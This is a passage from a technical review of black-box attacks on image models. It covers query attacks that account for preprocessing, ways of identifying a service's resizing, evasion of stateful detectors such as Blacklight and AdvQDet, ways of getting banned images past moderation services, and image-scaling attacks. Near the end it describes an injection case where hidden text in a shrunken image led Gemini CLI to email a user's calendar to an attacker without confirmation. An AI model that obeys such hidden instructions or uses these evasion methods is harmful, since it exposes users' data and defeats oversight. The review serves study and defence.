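Extra queries didn't close the gap between attacks that ignore preprocessing and attacks that account for it. Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump that searches among coarser patterns, with between 500 and 50,000 queries. Against nearest-neighbour resizing, the version that ignored preprocessing needed perturbations 4.5 to 4.8 times as long at every query count, and both versions levelled off near 10,000 queries. Against JPEG, the gap grew from 1.1 times at 500 queries to 2.5 times beyond 10,000, so the version that accounted for preprocessing gained more from the extra queries.

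Their conclusion that getting the preprocessor right matters more than choosing a strong attack holds for heavy resizing, but not for a light crop from 256 to 224 pixels. With heavy resizing, Sign-OPT, the weakest of the three untargeted attacks, reached 5.8 when it accounted for the resize, while HopSkipJump reached only 16.5 without accounting for it (lower is better). With the light crop, HopSkipJump reached 4.2 without accounting for the crop, better than Sign-OPT's 5.8 when it did account for it.

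Real systems apply several preprocessing steps in a row, and the advantage was smaller in that case. One pipeline shrank the image from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 and rounded it to the usual 256 levels. Accounting for all three steps reduced the perturbation of a targeted QEBA attack by a fifth, from 122.4 to 97.9. With JPEG compression in place of the rounding, the perturbation fell from 283.1 to 153.7.

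### Recovering a full-size picture

The attacker gets around a resize by shrinking the picture to 224 pixels before sending it. The service's own resize then leaves the picture unchanged, so the attack works directly on the model's input. This produces a small adversarial picture, but the attacker wants a full-size one that shrinks to it and looks as much like the original as possible.

Because resizing is linear, one can write it as a matrix M that multiplies the list of original pixel values. Each row of M holds the weights that produce one pixel of the small picture. If d is the change that the small picture needs, the full-size perturbation δ has to satisfy

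Mδ = d

There are more unknowns than equations, so many perturbations will do. Sitawarin and colleagues use the shortest:

δ* = M⁺d, where M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

M⁺ is called the pseudo-inverse of M, and this form of it applies when the rows of M are independent. Multiplying δ* by M gives MMᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹d = d, as required. Any other solution has the form δ* + v, where Mv = 0, meaning that v disappears when the picture shrinks. Since δ* equals Mᵀ times some vector w, its dot product with v is w · Mv = 0, and the two are at right angles. By Pythagoras,

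‖δ* + v‖² = ‖δ*‖² + ‖v‖²

so no other solution is shorter than δ*. The calculation needs no queries. It does assume that no pixel has to go outside its valid range, and it ignores rounding to whole levels.

For nearest-neighbour resizing, each row of M contains a single 1, so MMᵀ is the identity matrix and M⁺ is Mᵀ. The formula applies each change only to the pixel that survives resizing. The perturbation therefore has the same length at both sizes, which is why the table shows 3.7 against 3.6. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of four pixels. If the weights are equal, raising the average by one level means raising all four pixels by one level, which doubles the length of the perturbation. If one pixel has nearly all the weight, the length hardly grows. The measured 6.0 is 1.7 times 3.6, within this range. The same equation can also be used to hide one picture inside a larger one.

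Rounding and JPEG compression are not linear, and the attacker can't avoid them by sending a smaller picture. Instead, the attacker applies the preprocessing to each noisy trial picture before sending it, so the random directions used to estimate the gradient include only changes that survive the preprocessing. The attacker then carries the estimated gradient back to the original pixels through a smooth approximation of the preprocessing, and finally searches numerically for a nearby picture that still gets the wrong label.

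A query attack adapts a picture only to the system being queried. An attacker might test a picture on one service and then post it to a website that compresses it again, which can weaken the attack. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) made 150 pictures with each of four score-based query attacks on a local classifier and then compressed them as JPEGs. After compression, the classifier kept almost all its confidence in the wrong label for only 2% of the pictures made with SimBA, a widely used attack. The figure was 15% for the Square Attack, which adds large coloured squares, and 19% for the researchers' own method, which blurs its gradient estimates. The researchers attribute the higher figures to coarser patterns.

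### Finding out what the preprocessing is

An attacker rarely knows the preprocessing in advance, but can test guesses about it. Sitawarin and colleagues first look for an "unstable pair", two almost identical pictures with different labels. They start with any two pictures that the service labels differently and mix their pixels at random. The mixture replaces whichever picture has the same label as it, which roughly halves the number of pixels that differ. They repeat this until only one pixel differs, then narrow that difference to a single brightness level. The search takes about 40 queries.

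The two pictures are now extremely close to a boundary, on opposite sides of it. Almost any further change moves both to the same side, so they get the same label.

Suppose the attacker guesses that the service crops a 256-pixel picture to the central 224. The attacker changes many pixels in the outer border of both pictures and sends them again. If the guess is right, the changes never reach the model and the labels stay the same. If the service uses more of the picture, some of the changes reach the model and at least one label will probably change. For other kinds of preprocessing, the attacker runs the guessed step locally, changes random pixels by one level at a time, and keeps only the changes that don't affect the step's output. Sitawarin and colleagues repeat the test until a wrong guess would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

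They tried this on classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a company that runs public models, and checked the answers against the published settings. Each row comes from ten models picked at random:

| What the attacker has to identify | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Resize, from a list of common sizes and methods | 49 |
| Resize, any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Central crop of any size | 52 |
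| JPEG quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |

Crops take few queries to identify because the attacker can halve the range of possible sizes with each test. An unusual resize takes many more because the attacker may have to try the sizes one by one, and the number of queries varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543. In either case, the attacker only has to identify the preprocessing once and can use the result for every later picture. The method works only if the correct preprocessing is among the attacker's guesses.

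Only this identification step ran on hosted models. The attacks ran on the local ResNet-18, so the paper doesn't show a complete attack on a commercial service.

### Counting coloured squares

Models such as GPT and Claude answer in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, which makes an unstable pair harder to use. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to learn about their preprocessing. These models usually cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Hu and colleagues drew a six-by-six grid of coloured squares, asked the models how many squares it had along each side, and varied the size of the squares.

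If each square is exactly two or three patches wide, the edges of the squares fall between patches and every patch is a single colour. The model then has little direct evidence of where one square ends and the next begins, so it miscounts. Claude 3.7's accuracy fell sharply when the width of the squares was a multiple of 14 pixels, which implies that its patches are 14 pixels wide. For GPT-4.1-mini, the drops came at multiples of 16 pixels.

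GPT-4o showed no regular pattern, which suggested that it resized every picture to a fixed size S. Hu and colleagues therefore placed the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas of L by L pixels. Resizing the canvas to S multiplies the width of each square by S/L, so for patches of P pixels the failures should come at intervals of

T = P · L / S

With a canvas of 448 pixels, the interval was 14, so the canvas size S is 32 times the interval P. This ratio predicts intervals of 15, 16 and 17 for canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the failures occurred at those intervals.

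To find S, they resized test pictures to each candidate size beforehand and checked which versions got the same answers as the originals. When they compared 512 and 448 pixels, only the 512-pixel version matched in 320 cases and only the 448-pixel version matched in 109. The 512-pixel version also beat the other candidates easily, which gives a patch size of 16. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this directly, but the method gave the right answer for the Qwen models, whose settings are public.

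The full procedure took about 48,000 queries, but Hu and colleagues estimate that about 8,000 would show the same effect and cost $10 to $50. Even 8,000 is far more than the 49 queries needed for a common resize on Hugging Face, because the answers to a counting question vary and the attacker has to average over many pictures.

Knowing the preprocessing pipeline helped only moderately in an attack that transferred images from surrogate models without further queries. The success rate rose from 78.5% to 86.5% on GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7. The original attack already used random crops and flips during optimisation, which may have made it somewhat robust to unknown preprocessing.

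### Recent tests on commercial services

Attackers can get images past some moderation services without estimating a gradient. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pornographic images from a research collection and applied simple edits to those that each service had flagged as unsafe. Inverting the colours got 44.0% of the flagged images past Amazon's service, 6.3% past Google's and 8.1% past OpenAI's. Scattering black and white dots, with a limit on how much the image could change, got 45.5%, 31.7% and 30.4% past the same services, respectively.

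These edits are fixed attacks, but trying several strengths makes them crudely adaptive. On OpenAI's service, Alecci and colleagues tested a range of strengths for each image and recorded the weakest that worked. Every image got through at some strength of random noise, and half needed no more than about 40% of the strongest noise tested. This part of the study set no limit on damage to the images, so some that passed may have been barely recognisable.

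Liu and colleagues tested a decision-based attack on four commercial labelling services. It follows the general approach of RayS but begins from a better pattern, one that concentrates on the levels of detail to which classifiers tend to be most sensitive. As with Cai and colleagues' surrogates, general knowledge of classifiers takes the place of queries. They compared it with ADBA, the strongest earlier method in their tests, in untargeted attacks with an ε of about 13 levels:

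| Service | ADBA, success rate | New attack, success rate | New attack, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 20 |

The averages count only successful attacks. On ordinary classifiers, the attack uses about 15 queries per image to choose how coarse the starting pattern should be, which leaves only a handful for refining it. Adversarial training made the attack much harder. On an ImageNet classifier trained that way, two versions of the attack succeeded about half the time within 1,000 queries.

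The attack does not model the services' preprocessing. Its starting patterns consist largely of blocks of pixels that all change in the same direction, which should survive resizing and compression better than fine noise does. The limit of 13 levels also allows larger perturbations than the two or three levels that Sitawarin and colleagues measured for HopSkipJump.

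## Defences that watch for repeated queries

An attacker who uses a service's answers to estimate a gradient or follow a decision boundary has to keep sending slightly different versions of the same picture. Ordinary users seldom do this, so an operator can look for the repetition instead of inspecting each picture for a perturbation. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this approach in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), where "stateful" means that the defence keeps a record of past queries.

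One system used a feature extractor to compare each new picture with the 50 most similar ones from the same account, and banned the account if the average distance was too small. This works only if accounts are hard to replace. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran an attack that moved to a new account after every ban. The service answered 322 of the attack's 328 queries, and the attack succeeded.

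### How Blacklight works

Blacklight, their own detector, compares each query with earlier ones from every account. To do this quickly, it reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the colour values coarsely. It adds a secret random number s to each value x, wraps the result round at 255 and computes ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / 50⌋. This leaves six levels, so most small changes disappear.
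2. It lays the values out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows.
3. It hashes each window, which means converting it to a number from which nobody can feasibly work back to the contents. The hash also includes a secret value.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
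5. It compares the fingerprint with the stored ones and rejects the query if more than 25 hashes match any one of them.

If an attacker pushes one colour value across a rounding threshold, at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes change. On average, that replaces about 0.33 of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint, so the two versions of the picture still match. The attacker can't target those 50 hashes because predicting them would require the secret values.

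Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight query attacks on four classification tasks. It detected every attack, usually after two to eight queries, and flagged over 96% of the queries from every method except the slow Boundary Attack. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, HopSkipJump succeeded 99% of the time with about 12,400 queries.

They also tried to evade the detector by adding noise, rotating the pictures and taking larger steps, but all of these failed. An attacker who knew every setting except the secret values got queries past it, but only by changing the pictures so much that the model's answers no longer helped the attack.

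### Learning from the rejections

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a workable attack that uses rejections as feedback, since a rejection shows that two queries were too alike. The attacker uses early queries to learn how different the pictures have to be, then runs an ordinary attack with queries spaced about that far apart. If the detector still rejects a query, the attacker replaces it with another.

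They applied this to six existing attacks and ran each against Blacklight on 100 pictures per dataset:

| Attack | Answers it uses | Success before adapting | After, CIFAR-10 | After, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (Ilyas and colleagues' method) | Scores | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 0% | 93% | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 0% | 82% | 50% |
| QEBA | Label | 0% | 98% | 50% |
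| SurFree | Label | 0% | 81% | 93% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 0% | 98% | 38% |

Blacklight still made the attacks somewhat more expensive. NES needed about 1,500 queries on CIFAR-10 instead of 900, which adds less than a dollar at the usual commercial price of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. The largest increase, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, was about $18. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The older defence of banning accounts was weaker, because the standard attacks needed only 2 to 21 accounts to beat it.

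The results of a later test only partly match the earlier ones. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, ran the adapted HopSkipJump and Boundary attacks against Blacklight on 20 pictures from each dataset. On ImageNet the attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time, which is close to the earlier results given so few pictures. On CIFAR-10 neither succeeded once, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98%. That gap is too large to be chance. The two teams used different classifiers, and the adapted attacks have their own settings, so the high rates may depend on careful tuning. Blacklight also has other weaknesses. Liu and colleagues report that it detected none of the attacks made with a randomised version of their method, but 95 to 100% of those made with competing methods.

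### False alarms and memory

Ordinary users also send similar pictures. Li and colleagues ran Blacklight on 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 keywords, and it wrongly flagged 0.37% of them. They say Facebook's moderation systems handle 300 million images a day, so at the same rate Blacklight would wrongly reject about 1.1 million daily. They had first removed about 1,000 exact duplicates per keyword, which Blacklight would also have rejected, adding another 1.3%. People on social networks often repost the same picture.

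The false positive rate depends heavily on what users send. It was 1.74% on frames from YouTube videos of celebrities. Lee and colleagues used stills from camera footage, in which much of the background stays the same, and Blacklight flagged nearly all of the sequences they tested. When they tuned it to stop flagging them, it missed about half of the attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection rates for a general class of these defences, so better tuning can't entirely remove the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging harmless queries.

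Lee and colleagues' own detector looks for drift in the model's confidence as well as for similar queries. Each query in an attack depends on earlier answers, so confidence in the original label tends to drift as the attack proceeds. The detector first collects similar queries, then tests statistically for this drift once it has at least 15 of them. It caught all 100 attack sequences in each dataset and flagged none of the sequences of successive camera stills. Neither of the adapted attacks succeeded against its similarity check within 50,000 queries, though that test again used only 20 pictures per dataset.

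Memory is a smaller problem. A million Blacklight fingerprints take about 2 GB, so a day at Facebook's volume would need roughly 600 GB. Li and colleagues expect operators to clear the stored fingerprints every day or two, so an attacker can stop after each rejection and resume after the next reset. The 2020 version of their paper estimated that the fastest attack would need 1,092 resets, or about three years at one a day. That estimate assumes an attack that needs about a thousand queries. Cai and colleagues' surrogate method changed Google Cloud Vision's top label with 2.9 queries on average, so waiting for resets would delay it by only days.

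### DazzlePatch

After Feng and colleagues' results, the designers of three new detectors reported that the adapted attacks never succeeded against them. In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues got past all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. One detector, GWAD, looks for patterns in how consecutive queries differ, and the ordinary Square Attack beat it on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures. GWAD's designers had limited the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. But with a much smaller per-pixel limit, 63.7% of attacks still succeeded while also meeting the designers' limit.

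AdvQDet was the strongest of the three. It uses a version of the image model CLIP, trained to produce almost the same representation for an attacked picture as for the original. To evade it, Ali and colleagues designed DazzlePatch, which makes the queries look unrelated by putting the centre of the target picture inside the border of a different photograph each time. The attack alters the centre and restores the original border at the end, so the finished picture stays within the usual limit on how much each pixel can change.

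They also tested a countermeasure: random resized cropping, which cuts out a random part of each incoming picture and enlarges it. The crop often removes some of the changing border, which leaves more of the repeated centre for the detector to match. These are the success rates on 200 ImageNet pictures, where a picture counts as beaten if any run succeeds:

| Limit per pixel, and runs | Modified Square Attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, cropping added |
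|---|---|---|---|
| 13 levels, 1 run | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 13 levels, 10 runs | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 18 levels, 16 runs | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 23 levels, 22 runs | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

Cropping lowered the success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points, or about a third of the attack's successes in the last row. Random resizing and cropping had done little against attackers who could run the whole system themselves, but here the attacker can only send queries, and each one risks detection. Cropping still gives limited protection. When Ali and colleagues adjusted the attack to the crop and allowed 5,000 queries instead of 700, a single run at the smallest limit succeeded 17% of the time.

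The highest success rates require both larger changes and repeated runs. DazzlePatch reached 39% with changes of 13 levels, the size tested in the AdvQDet paper. Repeated runs are realistic if the operator clears the detector's memory daily, since 22 resets would then take about three weeks.

A false alarm from AdvQDet can also do more harm than rejecting the query would. When it flags a query, it returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier picture, so a user who sends a photograph of one speed limit sign could get back the label of another. On German traffic signs, it wrongly flagged 91% of 30 km/h signs as repeats of a sign from another class. A stricter similarity test reduced this to 32%.

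### What a flagged query costs

Counting queries can misstate the price of an attack even without a detector. Suppose someone wants to get a banned picture past a moderation service. Each attempt that the classifier recognises as banned may count against the account, while an attempt that it accepts costs almost nothing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the cost as

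cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those that the classifier labels as banned, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they guess that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

Existing attacks don't distinguish between queries that are flagged and queries that are accepted. They work along the boundary between the two labels, so typically at least half of their queries are flagged. RayS, one of the attacks that need the fewest queries, used 328 on ImageNet, of which 244 were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced the usual halving search, which crosses the boundary repeatedly, with one that approaches it in small steps from the accepted side and stops at the first flagged query. This search takes many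 more queries, but only one of them is flagged.

They compared the two methods on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had confidently labelled as unsafe:

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed at seven violations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The modified attack uses 38% more queries in total than the original but needs about half as many accounts. The account figure is calculated from Meta's rule of restricting a user for a day after seven violations, whereas the service attacked in the experiment charged the same for every query and didn't penalise anyone. The perturbations were also large enough to notice, at about 32 brightness levels.

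Avoiding flagged queries was much less practical for attacks that minimise the overall length of the perturbation, because the modified versions needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. The extra queries are also nearly identical images, which a detector like Blacklight would probably catch. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports further savings of up to 40% in some settings, but *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

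### Slower feedback

Like a penalty, a rate limit makes each answer harder to obtain. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, Feng and colleagues' version of HopSkipJump averaged 27,620 queries per successful attack. At 20 queries a minute, the limit for free users of Microsoft's face service, that takes 23 hours on one account, or one hour on 23 accounts. The limit therefore matters most where new accounts are hard to get, and a detector that compares queries across accounts makes it harder to divide the work.

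Neither measure affects a picture that the attacker prepared on a surrogate model and sends once, because it has no earlier queries to match. In Ali and colleagues' tests, 4.5% of pictures fooled the classifier behind AdvQDet on the first query. Attacks prepared on a surrogate succeed less often than those that use feedback, but stopping them depends on the classifier itself. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined their detector with existing defences against transferred attacks, and Li and colleagues suggest pairing Blacklight with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other models.

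## Images that change when a system shrinks them

An attacker who sends a picture only once doesn't always need to exploit a weakness in the model. In an image-scaling attack, the picture shows one thing at full size and another after the system shrinks it, and the model may describe the small copy correctly. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack with a picture that looked like a sheep to people but reached the classifier as a wolf.

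Resizing weakened the attacker's perturbation in most of the earlier cases, but this attack depends on it. The attacker chooses δ, without using the model f, so that the shrunken picture t(x + δ) looks like some other picture. The attack is fixed, because the attacker sends the picture unchanged, but it is also pipeline-aware. The same picture works on any model behind the same resizer, including an adversarially trained one, but may have no effect behind a different resizer.

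### How the small copy comes to differ

A digital image is a grid of samples, and shrinking it means keeping fewer of them. Recording a repeating pattern faithfully requires at least two samples for each repetition of its finest detail. With fewer, quite different patterns can produce the same samples. This is called aliasing. For example, if black and white stripes repeat every four pixels and the software keeps every fourth pixel, the smaller image is solid black or solid white, depending on where the sampling starts.

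Suppose a system shrinks a light grey picture, with every pixel at 200, to a quarter of its width and height. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each block of 4 by 4. If the attacker sets the copied pixels to 0, the small picture is completely black, even though 15 of every 16 pixels in the large picture are unchanged. Area scaling, which averages all 16 pixels in each block, would give 187.5, a slightly darker grey that is roughly what a person would see from a normal distance.

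Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out how much of a picture each resizing method reads. Each pixel of the small copy is a weighted average of the source pixels in a window σ pixels wide. The windows are β pixels apart, where β is the old width divided by the new one. If σ is smaller than β, there are gaps between the windows, and the pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. For a square picture, the share of pixels that matter is at most

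(σ / β)²

They then inspected the source code of three widely used image libraries. For a picture shrunk from 1,792 to 224 pixels, so that β = 8, the window widths they found give these upper limits:

| Method | OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 6.3% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 25% | 100% |
| Area | 100% | 100% |

OpenCV and TensorFlow used a window of fixed width for bilinear and bicubic resizing, while Pillow widened the window in proportion to β. Two systems that use bilinear resizing can therefore differ greatly in how exposed they are. The attacker also has some control over β through the size of the picture. Doubling the picture's width and height quarters the share of pixels that a fixed window reads.

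### Tests on four cloud services

Xiao and colleagues found that the attack worked against the default resizing method in each of three machine-learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They then tested it on image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, whose settings were not public. They assumed that each service used one of six common resizing methods and an input size between 201 and 300 pixels. Testing every combination took 150 queries per service.

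For the main test, the researchers collected 935 photographs in 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, and altered each one so that it showed a sheep when shrunk. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the highest-confidence label for every picture. Microsoft's Azure was less consistent but tagged more than 60% of the pictures as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

These rates cover only the services' answers, and the researchers did not measure whether people would have noticed the sheep. The photographs were 800 by 600 pixels, only 2.3 to 3.6 times the services' input sizes along each side. Quiring and colleagues later asked 36 people which of three classes they could see in altered pictures. With the OpenCV and TensorFlow resizers, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once this ratio exceeded 5. The 935 photographs were below that ratio, so some probably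 had visible traces of a sheep.

Xiao and colleagues note that an attack computed for the resize alone will often fail if the system crops or filters the picture before shrinking it, though an attacker who knows about the extra step can usually allow for it. But the standard PyTorch sequence resizes first, so the crop only trims the edges of a small copy that already shows the hidden picture. Colour also limits the attack, because hiding a black picture inside a white one leaves visible dark dots.

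All four companies acknowledged the problem. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent were working on fixes when Xiao and colleagues published, and Microsoft was discussing possible solutions with them.

### Resizing that reads every pixel

Xiao and colleagues suggested removing random rows and columns before resizing, or checking for a large change in colours between the original and the small copy. In one example, the similarity of the two colour distributions was 0.96 for an ordinary picture and 0.50 for an altered one. *Decamouflage* (2020) is a later framework for detecting these pictures. Quiring and colleagues preferred to prevent the attack, because a system that only detects it still has to handle the pictures it rejects.

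Their simplest defence is a resizer that uses every pixel. They tested this with 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs and the VGG19 classifier. An attack succeeded only if the classifier assigned the image to the hidden picture's class and people did not notice the hidden picture. Standard attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizing usually fooled the classifier, but the participants spotted the hidden class every time.

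The researchers then designed attacks for these defences. Against Pillow, they tried to make the changes less conspicuous by allowing large changes to only a few pixels. The success rate fell to zero for bilinear resizing and to one picture in 120 for bicubic, and that picture showed obvious traces of the hidden one. Against area scaling, two new attacks made the classifier identify the hidden picture every time, but only by overwriting most of the visible one. One attack changed about half of all pixels in a typical picture.

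They also let the attacker choose the visible photograph that best matched the hidden one. They assessed the disguise using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely two pictures match. They treated 25 decibels (dB) or more as a strong match and less than 15 dB as a failed disguise. The better attack averaged 8.6 dB with random pairs and 16 dB with chosen ones. Although 16 dB is just above the cut-off for a failed disguise, they report that the hidden picture was still visible in every case.

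The second defence cleans the picture and keeps the vulnerable resizer. It finds the pixels the resizer will read and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, excluding neighbours the resizer also reads. This stopped every standard attack and restored the original classification at least 99.6% of the time. On ordinary pictures, it changed about 1% of the classifier's answers. A faster version, which copies a random neighbour instead, changed between 2 and 11%.

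To beat the median filter, an attacker also has to change pixels around the ones the resizer reads. Quiring and colleagues found that the filter blocked the attack until the attacker could rewrite about 40% of the pixels around each one, and rewriting 20% already left clear traces. They proved that this attack makes the fewest possible changes if the filter's windows don't overlap, but in the actual filter they do.

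Defences that clean adversarial perturbations also did well in their designers' own tests and then failed. A better reason to trust area scaling is that it relies on arithmetic rather than on the difficulty of finding a gradient. Lowering the average of 16 pixels by 100 levels takes a total change of 1,600 levels, however the attacker's optimiser distributes it.

That arithmetic only limits how far the small copy can differ from a local average of the large one, so it does not fully support the paper's claim to prevent "all possible attack variants". The tests also required the attacker to replace one whole photograph with another. A short line of text needs much smaller changes, because it takes up only part of a picture and only has to be legible. This mattered little in 2020, because image classifiers did not follow written instructions.

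### Hidden instructions for Gemini

In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which applied the attack to models that follow instructions they read in images. Its pictures look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once a system shrinks them. This is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads make it act against its user's wishes.

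The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for Google's Gemini models. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets an assistant operate other applications. A user uploaded the image and saw no preview of the shrunken copy. Hidden text in that copy told the model to use Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker, and the model did so without asking for confirmation.

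Gemini CLI did not ask for confirmation because Zapier's default configuration for the connection set "trust" to true in the tool's settings file, which approves every action in advance. The theft required both the resizing, which hid the instruction from the user, and this setting, which let the instruction take effect without the user's approval. With the setting off, the user would have seen a request to email the calendar and could have refused it.

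Trail of Bits also got hidden text through to the model in these systems:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI product from another company

Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size picture while the model received the small one, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong. These demonstrations show that the attack can work on real products, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so we can't tell from them how often it works.

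No single picture would have worked on every system, because libraries that use the same named method can still differ in how they smooth the picture and line up the two grids. The researchers therefore had to identify each system's resizer first, by sending test patterns and examining the distortions that came back. They used this feedback to learn about the pipeline, as Sitawarin and colleagues did with labels, and then prepared a picture that needed no further feedback.

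Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images so that the system doesn't have to shrink them. If the system does shrink an image, it should show the user exactly the version the model will receive, including in command-line tools. The firm also recommends that text in an image never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. It considers this the strongest of the three measures, and it would also stop instructions hidden in other ways.

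The firm advises against relying on a less vulnerable resizing method, whereas Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling. The recommendations address different problems. Area scaling makes it much harder to hide one picture in another by changing a few pixels, but it doesn't stop a model from obeying text in a picture.

### Google's reply and current systems

According to a market-news summary by AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the product's default configuration, because a user would first have to turn off a safeguard. That is consistent with Trail of Bits' account, since the permissive setting came from Zapier's defaults rather than Google's. But users who accept Zapier's defaults may not realise they are turning off a safeguard in another company's product. Google's reply also covers only the theft and doesn't explain why users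 of Vertex AI Studio saw a different picture from the one the model received.

Google has since changed Gemini CLI to read configuration files only from folders the user has explicitly trusted (The Hacker News, 2026). It did so in response to a separate flaw that let an attacker run malicious code on the user's machine by planting a configuration file. This restriction probably wouldn't have prevented the calendar theft, because the permissive setting was in the user's own configuration.

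AI services shrink large pictures, though often not by much. Anthropic's standard setting reduces a 1920 by 1080 screenshot by a factor of about 1.3. When Quiring and colleagues hid a cat in a larger picture at that ratio, the result was visibly a mixture of the two images. OpenAI's "low" detail setting for GPT-6 Astra reduces the same screenshot by a factor of 3.75, which makes it easier to hide an image. An attacker can raise either ratio by sending a larger picture, unless the service refuses it. However, a high ratio helps an attacker little if the resizing method gives every pixel equal weight.

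### Chameleon's use of feedback

The Trail of Bits images stayed the same whatever the model answered. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) describes an adaptive version that changes the image after each answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its abstract reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for static attacks. The rest of the paper doesn't support these figures, which would be direct evidence of how much feedback adds to an image-scaling attack if they came from a fair comparison.

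The attack begins by adding weak random noise to a large picture, for example one of 4,368 by 4,368 pixels. It sends the result to the model and calculates a reward:

R = 10·s − 0.5·d − 0.2·(1 − c)

Here s is 1 if the attack has succeeded and 0 if not, d measures how far the picture has moved from the original, and c is the model's confidence in its answer. The attack then changes the noise to increase R and tries again, up to 50 times. One version, hill climbing, keeps a change only if the reward rises. The other, a genetic algorithm, combines pairs of earlier attempts and adds random variation. These are the main results, with the distortion converted to brightness levels:

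| | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 trials | 87 | 91 |
| "Decision manipulation rate" | 87% | 91% |
| Mean iterations to success | 23.4 | 31.7 |
| Model queries per trial | 12.47 | 15.84 |
| Mean distortion, out of 255 levels | 21.6 | 17.7 |

Neither success rate is 84.5%, and their average is 89%. The paper neither describes the static attack nor tabulates its results, so readers cannot tell which pictures it used or how many attempts it had. If a static attack did succeed 32.1% of the time, and repeated attempts were independent, five attempts would succeed at least once in about 86% of cases. The whole reported advantage could therefore come from repeated attempts, without the attack learning anything from the model's answers.

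The reward formula is another reason to doubt that the attack learned much. The search stops at the first success, so s is 0 for every earlier attempt, and the reward rises only if the picture moves closer to the original or the model becomes more confident. Neither change means that the hidden instruction is closer to working. When attacks succeeded, the model's confidence was 0.18 to 0.21 lower on average, although the formula rewards higher confidence.

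The query counts are also inconsistent. The published procedure queries the model once per iteration, so a trial with 23.4 iterations can't use only 12.47 queries. If failed trials ran to the limit of 50 iterations, the average for hill climbing would be nearly 27. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 20 candidates, and testing each once would take more than 15.84 queries.

Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible, but they did not test this with human viewers. An average distortion of 18 to 22 levels is larger than the maximum of 16 that Kurakin and colleagues allowed for any pixel of their printed images. It corresponds to about 21 to 23 dB on the scale Quiring and colleagues used, below the 25 dB they counted as a strong match. The largest distortion was 56 levels.

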